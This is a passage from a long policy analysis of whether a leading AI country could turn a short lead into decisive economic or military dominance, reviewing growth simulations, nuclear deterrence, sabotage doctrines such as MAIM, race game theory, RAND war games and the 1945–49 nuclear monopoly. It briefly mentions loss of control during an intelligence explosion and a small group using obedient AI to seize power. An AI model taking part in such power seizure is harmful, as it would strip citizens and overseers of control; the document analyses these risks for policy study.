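| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

About 20% of runs converge however long the head start is. A longer head start only makes the diverging runs more extreme. For a 100-fold gap to open in 20 years, the leader's income must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. In runs where the gap grows but stays under 100-fold, the leader ends up only about 30% richer on average, a much milder outcome than the term "decisive economic advantage" implies.

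Of the 2,024 runs that reach a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) have a positive λ₁ and so contain an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reach it through the hardware loop and only two through the development flywheel, because a shortage of hardware soon limits growing deployment. According to Sytsma's summary, the median time to a 100-fold gap is about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one, and the fastest explosions take about three years.

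Sytsma concludes that a leader may not need to reach the frontier first if it wins in deployment and infrastructure. The model allows this, but only 82 runs reach a 100-fold gap that way.

### Closing third markets to the leader

A further experiment bears most directly on market share. Sytsma took the runs that ended in a 100-fold gap, went back to the moment when the leader's income first reached five times the follower's, and tried two policies against the leader from then on.

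Under "ecosystem containment", the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of allied and third countries, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The medium version lowers ρ by 20%, β by 10% and λ₂ by 0.02. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to build infrastructure. The medium version lowers β and μ by 20%, λ₁ by 0.04 and λ₃ by 0.02, and raises τ by 40%. For both policies, the changes are half as large in the weak version and 1.5 times as large in the strong version.

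The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevents the 100-fold gap.

| Type of run | Policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Intelligence explosion | Denial | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| No explosion | Containment | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |
| No explosion | Denial | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |

If an explosion is under way, containment, which closes third markets to the leader, almost never prevents the 100-fold gap and delays it by an average of about a month at most. This supports the claim that foreign customers don't matter to a country whose AI improves itself. Without an explosion, containment works somewhat more often, in 10% to 19% of runs, but there are so few of these runs that this amounts to only about 8 to 16. Denial works far better in both cases, which suggests that the leader depends more on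 hardware and technology than on customers abroad.

But much of this difference comes from the model's assumptions. The model has no third countries, so the experiment represents losing their markets only by changing a few parameters, and Sytsma chose the size of each change by judgement. Strong containment lowers β by 15%, while strong denial lowers it by 30% and also directly affects λ₁ and hardware investment.

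Containment also lowers ρ and λ₂, but this often has no effect. While hardware is scarce, income depends on x and h, which z does not affect. Lowering ρ and λ₂ then reduces how much AI the leader would like to deploy, but not how much it can deploy. Nearly all the runs without an explosion reach the 100-fold gap through the hardware loop, so containment has to work almost entirely through its small cut to β. Containment does not change μ, although losing foreign revenue would probably leave the leader with less money for chips.

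The experiment also begins when the leader already has five times its rival's income, a lead it may have used foreign markets to build. Both policies work better when the follower acts early, and strong denial prevents about a quarter of the explosion cases if it starts soon enough.

### A leader with few customers

None of the 4,000 runs resembles the case of countries A and B. In the simulations, the leader starts ahead in deployment and hardware as well as technology, whereas A has better technology but only a seventh of B's share of AI use.

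The equations can still give a rough answer for A and B. Suppose B's larger share gives it seven times A's deployment, and both have plenty of hardware. To illustrate an intelligence explosion, Sytsma sets λ₁ at 0.1, λ₂ at −0.1, and β and ρ at 0.1. With those values, A eventually pulls ahead if its technology starts out more than 2.2 times as good as B's. Below that ratio, B learns enough from its wider use to overtake A and then pull away.

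To illustrate the development flywheel, Sytsma sets λ₁ and λ₂ at −0.2 and β and ρ at 0.9. With these values, A's technology has to be more than seven times as good.

In the hypothetical example where country A automates its research, A's systems are 1.4 times as capable as B's on the first day and 64 times as capable six months later. If capability translates directly into x, B's market share would outweigh A's lead in both cases on the first day, but in neither case six months later. Market share could therefore decide the outcome early on and become irrelevant within months, if A's technology improves that fast.

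### What the percentages mean

The simulations do not give the probability of a decisive economic advantage. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the draws assume an intelligence explosion from the start. The gap diverges in all of them.

One can roughly undo this choice by reweighting the runs. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have a positive λ₁, and 1,942 of those (78%) reach a 100-fold gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, 82 (about 5%) reach it, and more than half converge. Someone who thinks an explosion has a 10% chance should expect a 100-fold gap in about 13% of cases, compared with 51% in the simulations. The 13% figure still assumes that the ranges for everything else are reasonable.

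The upper limit for λ₁ comes from Eth and Davidson's work on the software intelligence explosion. They put recent software progress at one doubling about every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year (ln 2 divided by 0.5). Sytsma supposes that automation makes this four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for technology in the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying by the follower:

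λ₁ = 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

Sytsma rounds this down to 0.5. The one-half figure has some support, since earlier estimates attribute roughly 40% to 60% of AI progress to better algorithms. The one-quarter figure is a guess, and doubling it would double the limit.

The calculation also has a problem with units. It gives the speed at which x grows, but the model multiplies λ₁ by x to get that speed. The two agree only when x is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. If x grew from there by 0.5 a year, the leader's technology would be 20 times as good after four years. With λ₁ at 0.5 and nothing else acting on the gap, it would be about 1,600 times as good. For leads smaller than 2.7-fold, the same mistake makes the gap grow too slowly. Since the model concerns gaps that become very large, the mistake probably makes extreme outcomes too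 common.

The lower limit is also doubtful, because copying in AI is probably faster than the model assumes. At −0.30, the fastest catch-up the model allows, closing half of a technology gap would take 2.3 years. Sytsma bases this limit on how quickly older kinds of research lose their value. But Chinese AI models have recently stayed about three or four months behind American ones. If copying were no faster than the model allows, this lag could stay constant only if Chinese laboratories' own research advanced at least 90% as fast as American research. That is possible, but hard to reconcile with their shortage of chips and reliance on distillation.

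Catch-up matters just as much in other models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country that restrains its AI development while a follower six months behind continues at full speed. How soon the follower catches up depends on diffusion, the spread of the leader's advances. Sytsma keeps the rate of catch-up fixed for each run, but acknowledges that copying might speed up as the gap widens, because the follower has more to gain from it. The gap would then level off at a large size instead of growing forever.

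Unlike the growth models of AI research, Sytsma's model also sets no limit on how good software can become, so an intelligence explosion continues for all 20 years. The lack of a limit matters most for the slower explosions, which take a decade or more to produce a 100-fold gap.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Sytsma's model compares income per person, so it leaves out the size of the two blocs. If B has a fifth of A's income per person but four times as many people, its total output is 80% of A's. Size is central to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), where Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone.

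When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. Davidson expects this to stop being true once AI and robots can do all work, because a country could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output. Bigger economies would grow faster:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

In one model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so an economy twice as big grows twice as fast. Suppose one country starts with an output of 60 and initially grows at 3% a year, while another starts with 40 and initially grows at 2%. After 30 years they produce 600 and 100. After 33 years they produce 6,000 and about 118. The larger country's output becomes infinite soon afterwards, so the model can describe only a limited period. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

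The formula treats each country as if it did not trade. Countries that trade with one another grow like a single larger economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country had the same AI and the others traded among themselves, they would outgrow the United States. A country can therefore outgrow the rest of the world only if it produces more than half of world output.

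Davidson replies that the leader in AI might reach that level. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during its industrialisation, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. But Britain started from a very small share, which is much easier to multiply. Davidson also notes that the United States and its allies together already produce over half of world output. At least half of the bloc's output comes from the allies, so America's advantage would then depend on keeping them.

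No country makes everything it needs. The United States cannot produce advanced chips without foreign suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the circuits. Davidson argues that a leader with over half of world output could withstand a break in trade. If output fell to a third of its previous level everywhere, the leader would still have more than half of what remained and would soon recover. It could also get better terms by threatening to stop trading, or gradually reduce its dependence on other countries.

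This answer assumes that both sides lose equally. If the leader starts with 60% of world output and falls to a third of its former level, while the others fall only by half, the two sides end up with equal output. If the others lose less than half, the leader becomes the smaller economy and the formula works against it. A country that relies on a few foreign suppliers for chips could easily lose more than those suppliers do.

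Davidson finds the objection that technology spreads the most convincing. A follower can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States. AI is hard to keep secret, because even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a chart of how performance rose with computing power, made similar systems easier to build. Physical products are even harder to keep secret, since a buyer can take a robot apart.

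Davidson replies that a determined government could restrict the sales that spread its technology. Its own companies would compete to make those sales, and blocking the sales would make the country poorer in the short run. He therefore thinks a country would need over half of world output, a willingness to give up income, strong internal coordination and a large effort to stop others from copying its technology. He considers this most likely if the United States and its allies extend their export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. It could also happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and economy.

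How fast the follower could copy the leader's inventions depends on its own AI. If it has only human engineers, an invention may be obsolete before they work out how to make it. If its AI is nearly as good as the leader's, copying could speed up along with invention. Kokotajlo's argument that leaks would not keep pace with AI research is therefore strongest when the leader is already far ahead.

Countries might also hesitate to join a bloc that aimed to outgrow everyone else. If 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. Davidson doubts that this risk would stop them, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

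A temporary lead might become permanent if the leader used it to claim new resources, above all the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of these resources.

### One company with a short lead

The same approach can be used to estimate roughly how much a lead of several months is worth. Davidson imagines that one company has sole access to the best AI and spends $1 trillion on factories, machines and other physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If a rival will match the company's AI in nine months, the company's capital must double every month to overtake everyone else's by then, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion.

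Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI arrives. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to about $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later decided that the relevant moment was the end of a software intelligence explosion, when AI would be far better at designing robots. He now rates the company's chances higher than he first did, though he still considers success plausible but unlikely.

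A company that managed this would need few customers, but at first it would need a great deal of equipment from other firms. If its lead in AI were short, its suppliers could wait a few months and deal with a rival instead, which would let them secure a large share of the gains.

### Whether selling AI abroad helps the leader

The two models treat sales abroad in almost opposite ways. If foreign use counts as deployment in Sytsma's model, selling abroad can only help the leader, because foreign customers add to its learning and income without changing how fast the follower copies. Sytsma acknowledges that the model leaves out trade and suggests that buying AI-intensive products from the leader might give the follower less reason to develop its own.

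Davidson expects selling AI abroad to make the leader richer but also to help others catch up. AI can supply ideas and instructions, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. He therefore expects American AI to tell German workers how to build new robots in German factories. If several American companies compete to offer this service, the German firms may keep most of the gains. Even if a single American company kept the profits, Germany would have the robots and the experience of making them.

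A ban on such sales would slow the spread of technology, but it would cost American companies much of their revenue and could send their customers to Chinese suppliers.

One can put both effects into the equation for technology. Suppose that selling abroad widens the deployment gap by s and speeds up copying by δ. If hardware is plentiful, the change in the growth of the technology gap is:

βs − δx

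The benefit of exporting, βs, is the same whatever the leader's lead, but the loss, δx, grows with the lead. With invented values of 0.2 for β, 0.5 for s and 0.1 for δ, exports help the leader as long as its technology is less than about 2.7 times as good as the follower's, and hurt it above that. Exports add 0.10 a year to the gap in either case, but they subtract 0.03 a year when the leader's technology is 1.4 times as good and 0.42 when it is 64 times as good.

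Export income would raise the turning point if the leader spent it on hardware. The turning point also depends on what the leader sells, because selling access to a model gives away less than selling its weights or a robot.

A country that expects an intelligence explosion may gain most by selling widely while its lead is small and holding back its best systems once the lead is large. But customers who foresee this have a reason to keep a second supplier from the start.

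## Strategic analyses and war games on turning a lead into power

Sytsma and Davidson ask whether a leading country could grow much richer than its rivals. Proponents of the dominance doctrine mainly expect such a country to win by force, using cyberattacks, new weapons, huge numbers of drones or some way of defeating nuclear deterrence. A country six months ahead has about six months to turn its AI's designs into something its armed forces can use.

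### From a design to a usable force

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon imagines an AI with brilliant ideas for drone swarms. Someone still has to build the factories and work out how to produce the drones. An armed force then has to reorganise around them, which takes thousands of decisions by people who want different things and know things the AI doesn't. Better AI speeds up the design, but the later steps depend on machines, materials and organisations. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects many of the advantages of advanced AI to take years to become tangible for the same reason.

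The times in this table are rough judgements, not measurements, and capable robots could shorten all of them.

| Route | What the leader must build | How it can test it | What fielding requires | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Attack software | On copies of the target's systems | Hidden access to the real systems | Weeks to months |
| Mass-produced drones | Factories, plus motors, batteries and chips | In exercises | Trained units, launch sites and communications | One to several years |
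| New kinds of weapon | Prototypes, then factories | In repeated physical trials | New units and tactics | Several years |
| Disarming nuclear strike | Sensors and weapons that can reach every launcher | Only in parts | Everything in place at once, without the enemy noticing | Many years, if ever |
| National missile defence | Sensors and interceptors for a whole country | Against a few missiles at a time | Cover against every means of delivery | Many years, if ever |

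Cyberattack is the quickest route, and Anthropic's estimate that a government could field a new capability within weeks is plausible here. The attacker has to find flaws in the systems its target actually uses, break in and stay hidden until the attack. It can practise on copies of those systems, but a failed rehearsal on the target's own network could expose the attacker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces. That record comes from human hackers, so it is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

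The damage may also be temporary. Fearon argues that an attacker who disabled an enemy's nuclear command system would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the enemy repaired it. A cyberattack could therefore begin a war or give the leader more time, but the leader would need other means to make its effects permanent.

Drones could do more lasting damage, but a short lead leaves little time to make them. Suppose country A can produce a million drones a year when it automates its research, and its factory capacity then doubles every year, about the rate Davidson expects for physical capital just after AGI arrives. In six months A would make about 600,000 drones, compared with 500,000 if capacity had not grown. If capacity doubled every month, A would make 7.6 million. With yearly doubling, A's advantage would have to come almost entirely from better drones, including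 better software for those it already owns. A rival that started with more factories could still end up with more drones.

New kinds of weapon take longer because they need prototypes and trials before production can start. The Manhattan Project began in 1942 and took about three years to reach its first nuclear test. A superintelligence might replace many trials with simulations, but it would have to check those against reality. Biological weapons, another of Aschenbrenner's methods for exploiting a short lead, could threaten a rival's population, but so can the nuclear weapons the United States and China already have.

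### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to hit back. Fearon argues that AI could end this protection only by enabling either a first strike that destroys all of an enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against any that survive. He thinks neither is likely.

A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Suppose the enemy has 100 launchers with one missile each, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. If the failures are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. A missile defence that stops nine in ten of the surviving missiles would raise the chance that none gets through to about 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk of losing at least one city.

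An attacker also could not know these percentages in advance, because it can test its sensors and missiles separately but can't rehearse the whole operation. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. Failures might also be correlated, since a decoy that fools one sensor could fool every sensor of the same type. Fearon cites Edward Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which argues that an enemy can make the search arbitrarily harder by adding decoys and other deceptions.

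In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think, like Aschenbrenner, that AI might find every submarine and mobile launcher. They don't show that this is technically feasible, but their argument depends only on governments fearing that it might be.

A country that feared for its missiles could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Fearon suggests that it could smuggle small devices into the attacker's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs, or hide weapons in the sea or in distant orbits. Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence.

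Poseidon also shows that countermeasures can take a long time. Vladimir Putin unveiled it in 2018, 16 years after the United States withdrew from the treaty that limited missile defences. A rival with only a few months to respond would need quicker measures, such as dispersing its launchers or preparing to fire at the first warning of an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect fear of a first strike to push nuclear powers towards being ready to fire on warning, which makes an accidental war more likely.

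If deterrence holds, economic superiority loses much of its military value. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority has not forced it to stop developing them. Fearon compares a conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may bid higher.

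Nuclear deterrence protects country B's territory better than it protects B's customers. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a country subdue opponents without disturbing that balance. Many countries that buy B's AI have no nuclear weapons, and B would probably not risk its own cities to keep a cloud contract. A could therefore use a large non-nuclear advantage to pressure B's customers. But if A cannot coerce B itself, B can keep developing AI and earning money from its remaining market share.

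Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that anyone can predict what a superintelligence could do to nuclear forces. They compare people who try to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They also accuse Fearon of discounting superintelligence because it is hard to conceive of, and reply that viruses once were too.

This is a good reason not to rule out a disarming strike, but it does not make one likely. Fearon notes that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, governments would have reason to destroy all AI projects, including their own, because nobody could be trusted with such power. Someone who wants to race therefore needs a more specific account of what AI will be able to do.

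### How far ahead the leader must be

A rival with nearly equal AI could use it to counter each of these routes by repairing its networks, jamming drones and designing decoys. This lends some support to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubt that a lead of one level would be enough, when dominance might require 15 levels.

The best reply is that an intelligence explosion could open such a gap quickly. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* agrees that there is no threshold that a country wins by crossing first, and that China would be unlikely to lose its power if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's. But it argues that an intelligence explosion could lead to a decisive strategic advantage. For a six-month lead to equal 15 levels, A would have to pass a new level about every 12 days. That pace would be extraordinary, although some of the growth models allow it.

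A would then be far ahead, but perhaps only for six months, since B could go through the same explosion once its own AI was good enough. Of the routes in the table, only cyberattack clearly fits within that time. A might not need to defeat B's army, though, because it could use the six months to disable the data centres where B was automating its research. That would keep B from catching up while A built weapons that take longer to produce.

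This makes the reply much stronger, because A could use an early success to gain time for the next one. But A would still have to interrupt B's research for years rather than weeks, and B could see an attack on its data centres as an act of war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that the risk of losing control is greater during an intelligence explosion. This lowers the chance that the leader benefits from its lead, but it isn't evidence that the lead would be small or that a leader that kept control would fail to use it.

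### How rivals might act first

B could also attack before A's advantage becomes overwhelming. Hendrycks and colleagues base a theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on this threat. Under MAIM, each major power watches the others' AI projects. If one tries to gain a monopoly on power, the others sabotage its projects, first through covert operations that spoil training runs, then through open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. In this theory, no government attempts a monopoly because each expects this response.

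Sabotage could be useful even if it only delays a project. If A's systems double in capability every month and B stops A's work for three of its six months, A ends up with eight times B's capability instead of 64 times.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM already describes the AI powers' position. To keep it stable, they want governments to say clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see into them. As evidence that states consider preventive attacks, they cite American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. But the United States did not attack, so the example also shows a much stronger country holding back.

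Mazarr, who had criticised MAIM earlier with two RAND colleagues, considers the threat unconvincing. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify a war, and there is no obvious time to attack. A leader that reached superintelligence before being attacked could probably prevent the attack. He also argues that MAIM misreads the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

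Outside observers would find it particularly hard to choose when to strike. Miles Brundage, writing in the same Perry World House volume as Fearon, thinks countries can roughly estimate how much computing power others have. It is much harder to tell from outside what they are using it for, because a data centre that serves customers could look like one that improves the next AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage to delay AI at best. Researchers can improve algorithms without large data centres, and better algorithms and chips may eventually make them unnecessary. If companies also learned to defend themselves against hacking, bombing would be the only threat left. Deterrence would then depend on a government's willingness to risk nuclear war based on what it believed was happening inside a building.

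Rendall and colleagues see reasons both for and against expecting a country to risk war over a rival's AI research. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take the same risk if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Like Bauschard, they also fear that a race could bring war over Taiwan.

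Together, these analyses cast doubt on whether a campaign of sabotage against A would succeed, but A would still be at risk. It would have to protect data centres, power supplies and staff throughout its lead, while B would only need to cause enough delay to catch up.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions that make winning a race to superintelligence attractive also make the race dangerous for the country that enters it. If superintelligence would give decisive power to whoever controls it, and governments understand this, the losing side has a strong reason to start a war. A race also leaves less time to make sure people can control the AI. If the winner keeps control, its leaders could use the same power against their own citizens.

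A proponent can reply that the other side may not share these assumptions, but that is harder to argue when American officials and company leaders describe the stakes in public. A proponent can also reply that the other side may race regardless. That is hard to support at present, since Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and add that an American race could persuade it to start.

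The Manhattan Trap also criticises Aschenbrenner's plan to win the race to superintelligence and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. The plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either to intimidate China into accepting American terms or to overthrow its government with acceptable losses. The paper mainly argues against trying to win. Of its arguments, only the danger of war is also relevant to whether a leader could keep its lead long enough to use it.

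### How the size of the prize changes the choice

Game theory can show when it is rational to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two equally strong countries that each choose to develop AGI cautiously or quickly. The country that gets there first receives a payoff F, and the other receives a smaller payoff S. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one is cautious, its chance falls to x. If either country hurries, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

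Suppose F is 100, c is 12 and x is 20%. The table shows what each country can expect if coming second is worth 20 and if it is worth 70.

| Choices | Second place worth 20 | Second place worth 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 60 each | 85 each |
| One hurries | 72 for the country that hurries, 24 for the other | 82 for the country that hurries, 64 for the other |
| Both hurry | 48 each | 73 each |

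When second place is worth only 20, each country does better by hurrying whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both end up with 48, although they could have had 60 by being cautious. When second place is worth 70, a country that hurries while the other is cautious gets 82 instead of 85, but if it expects the other to hurry, it should hurry too. Mutual caution and mutual hurrying are then both stable, and the countries need a way to trust each other.

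In general, a country gains by abandoning caution first if:

(0.5 − x)(F − S) > c

With these numbers, the choice changes when the gap between first and second place is 40.

The value of second place, S, includes whatever a country gains from using AGI that someone else developed, so a large base of customers and firms that already use AI could raise S. Someone who believes that market share will be worthless should set S close to zero, which makes racing the better strategy in the model, while someone who expects the second country to keep a profitable industry should set S much higher. The model cannot be used to test which belief is right.

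The result also changes if the race lasts many rounds and countries earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. With second place worth 20 and a 10% chance that AGI arrives in each round, both countries can remain cautious if mutual caution earns each of them at least 1.3 points more per round than hurrying alone would. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be at least 12 points. Staying cautious therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer. It may be hard from the start, because a company that releases better models sooner usually earns more than a slower one.

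Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as equals, but Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one to be ahead. In their model, winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything. An uncontrolled superintelligence inflicts a loss of C on both countries, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing one.

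With low uncertainty about who will win, a pause by both countries is stable only if the follower considers the cost of losing control to be at least:

C = 5.18 × W × p − 1

Here p is the leader's chance of winning if both countries pause.

| Winner's advantage, W | Minimum C if the countries are equal (p = 0.5) | Minimum C if one is ahead (p = 0.73) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.59 | 2.79 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 1.65 |
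| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.51 |

If the winner takes everything and the countries are equal, an agreement to pause holds only if losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If one country is ahead, the follower's threshold rises to 2.8, because it will probably lose if it pauses and so has more reason to break the agreement. With a winner's advantage of 0.4, a much smaller fear of losing control is enough to maintain the agreement. Widespread belief in a decisive advantage therefore makes restraint harder, even if the belief is false.

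"Pause" is misleading here, since one country still reaches superintelligence even if both pause. The model is about careful and careless development. Roussel and colleagues also assume the race ends with the first superintelligence, so they leave out the months in which a follower might still catch up.

Small changes to the payoffs can reverse such results. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a game in which racing alone is worth 4 points and mutual restraint is worth 3, so racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. Because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, they lower the first figure to 3, and racing no longer beats restraint if the other side holds back. They chose these numbers by judgement, and the other modellers chose most of theirs the same way. The models are therefore more useful for identifying which beliefs lead to a race than for predicting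 whether one will happen.

### RAND's exercises and the Rideout strategy

In war games, people have to make such a judgement quickly. In *Two Moonshots*, which RAND ran six times, the players advised the American president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed what it considered the threshold for AGI, and asked the government for direct support.

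Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that players often recommended investment and looser energy regulations. Players also looked for ways to give companies access to secret government data. They disagreed about what would happen to the United States if China reached AGI first. Many of their other recommendations depended on the answer, so they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its owner a durable first-mover advantage and what the owner could do with it in the long run.

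Players who believed in such an advantage favoured aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' views of the advantage also affected how willing they were to consider measures that could help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

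So the players started from different beliefs about the value of being first, and the exercise could not show which was correct. China's decision was scripted, and no one had to build a weapon or use it against an opponent who fought back. The game is useful evidence about how officials might behave. It suggests that a government could take drastic steps before it knew whether the advantage of being first was real.

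Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". By the time of that account, RAND had run 52 two-hour games, each with about 13 players, based on nine scenarios. Running that many games can show which questions players keep failing to answer, but not how long it takes to field a drone force or find a submarine.

Another approach is to prepare for the possibility that someone else reaches AGI first. Frelinger and Mueller's "Rideout" strategy is to make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against whatever new weapons a rival's AI produces, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They take the idea from the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry became more stable as each side became harder to disarm.

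Mazarr proposes a similar arrangement called "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, and hide, disperse and harden its data centres. This promise would be hard to trust on its own, but the defences would help even if China broke it.

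Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and be better at some tasks than at others, so that no single step gives one country complete superiority. If it arrived within weeks, there might be no time to build the defences he recommends. But if he is right, country B could use the same strategy against A, keeping its networks, weapons and research going until its own AI caught up, without having to match A's best system in the meantime.

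## Earlier powers that were first with a decisive technology

Both sides appeal to history. Sceptics mostly cite the American nuclear monopoly after 1945, which lasted four years and gained the United States less than many Americans had hoped. Davidson cites Britain in the Industrial Revolution, and Kokotajlo cites the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men helped bring down states with millions of people.

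### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first nuclear bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Graylin cites this short monopoly as evidence against a decisive advantage in AI. But four years could be long enough for a country with enough bombs to gain a decisive advantage, and the United States had very few for most of that time. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official counts, and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures.

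| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

According to official figures, the United States built 123 atomic bombs in 1949, the year its monopoly on them ended, and only 56 in the four years before.

The United States would also have had trouble using its bombs. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter, only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry a nuclear weapon before mid-1948, and they needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A team of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit its target, and the typical miss was about three kilometres.

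The Soviet Union had much stronger ground forces in Europe, and American planners thought it could overrun the continent in about six months. Holloway reports in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that an American military committee concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the country. Under the war plan approved that December, campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945 were expected to decide the war.

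The American nuclear monopoly did not stop Soviet gains in Eastern Europe, largely because Soviet troops were already there when the war ended. The United States would have had to drive them out, and Stalin had little reason to believe that it would destroy Moscow over the government of Poland. American leaders had no clear strategy for turning the bomb into concessions, according to a Carnegie Corporation of New York article (1995). Stalin expected them to try, and Holloway argues that Stalin compromised less as a result because he feared looking weak.

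The bomb did bring some advantages. The book chapter argues that it made Stalin careful. He withdrew from Iran in 1946 and dropped his demands on Turkey. When he blockaded Berlin in 1948, he left the Western airlift largely alone, although jamming its radars would have done much to cripple it. The chapter concedes there is little direct evidence that fear of the bomb shaped his decisions over Berlin. Holloway also credits the monopoly with giving Americans the confidence to commit to defending Western Europe in 1949. These gains mostly protected countries already outside Soviet control.

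Sam Roggeveen points out in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that being first mattered more in the Second World War. Two atomic bombs helped force Japan to surrender, but Japan was already close to defeat and had no powerful ally left.

Espionage shortened the monopoly and reduced its value while it lasted. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave Moscow details of the bomb's design, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians commonly estimate this saved the Soviets one or two years. Fuchs also revealed how few bombs the United States had, so Stalin knew it had little ability to carry out its threats.

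Spies could not supply the Soviet Union with uranium or factories. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that an American-led trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, which significantly slowed the Soviet project. But uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful, and Stalin could force the country to put the bomb first despite its ruined economy.

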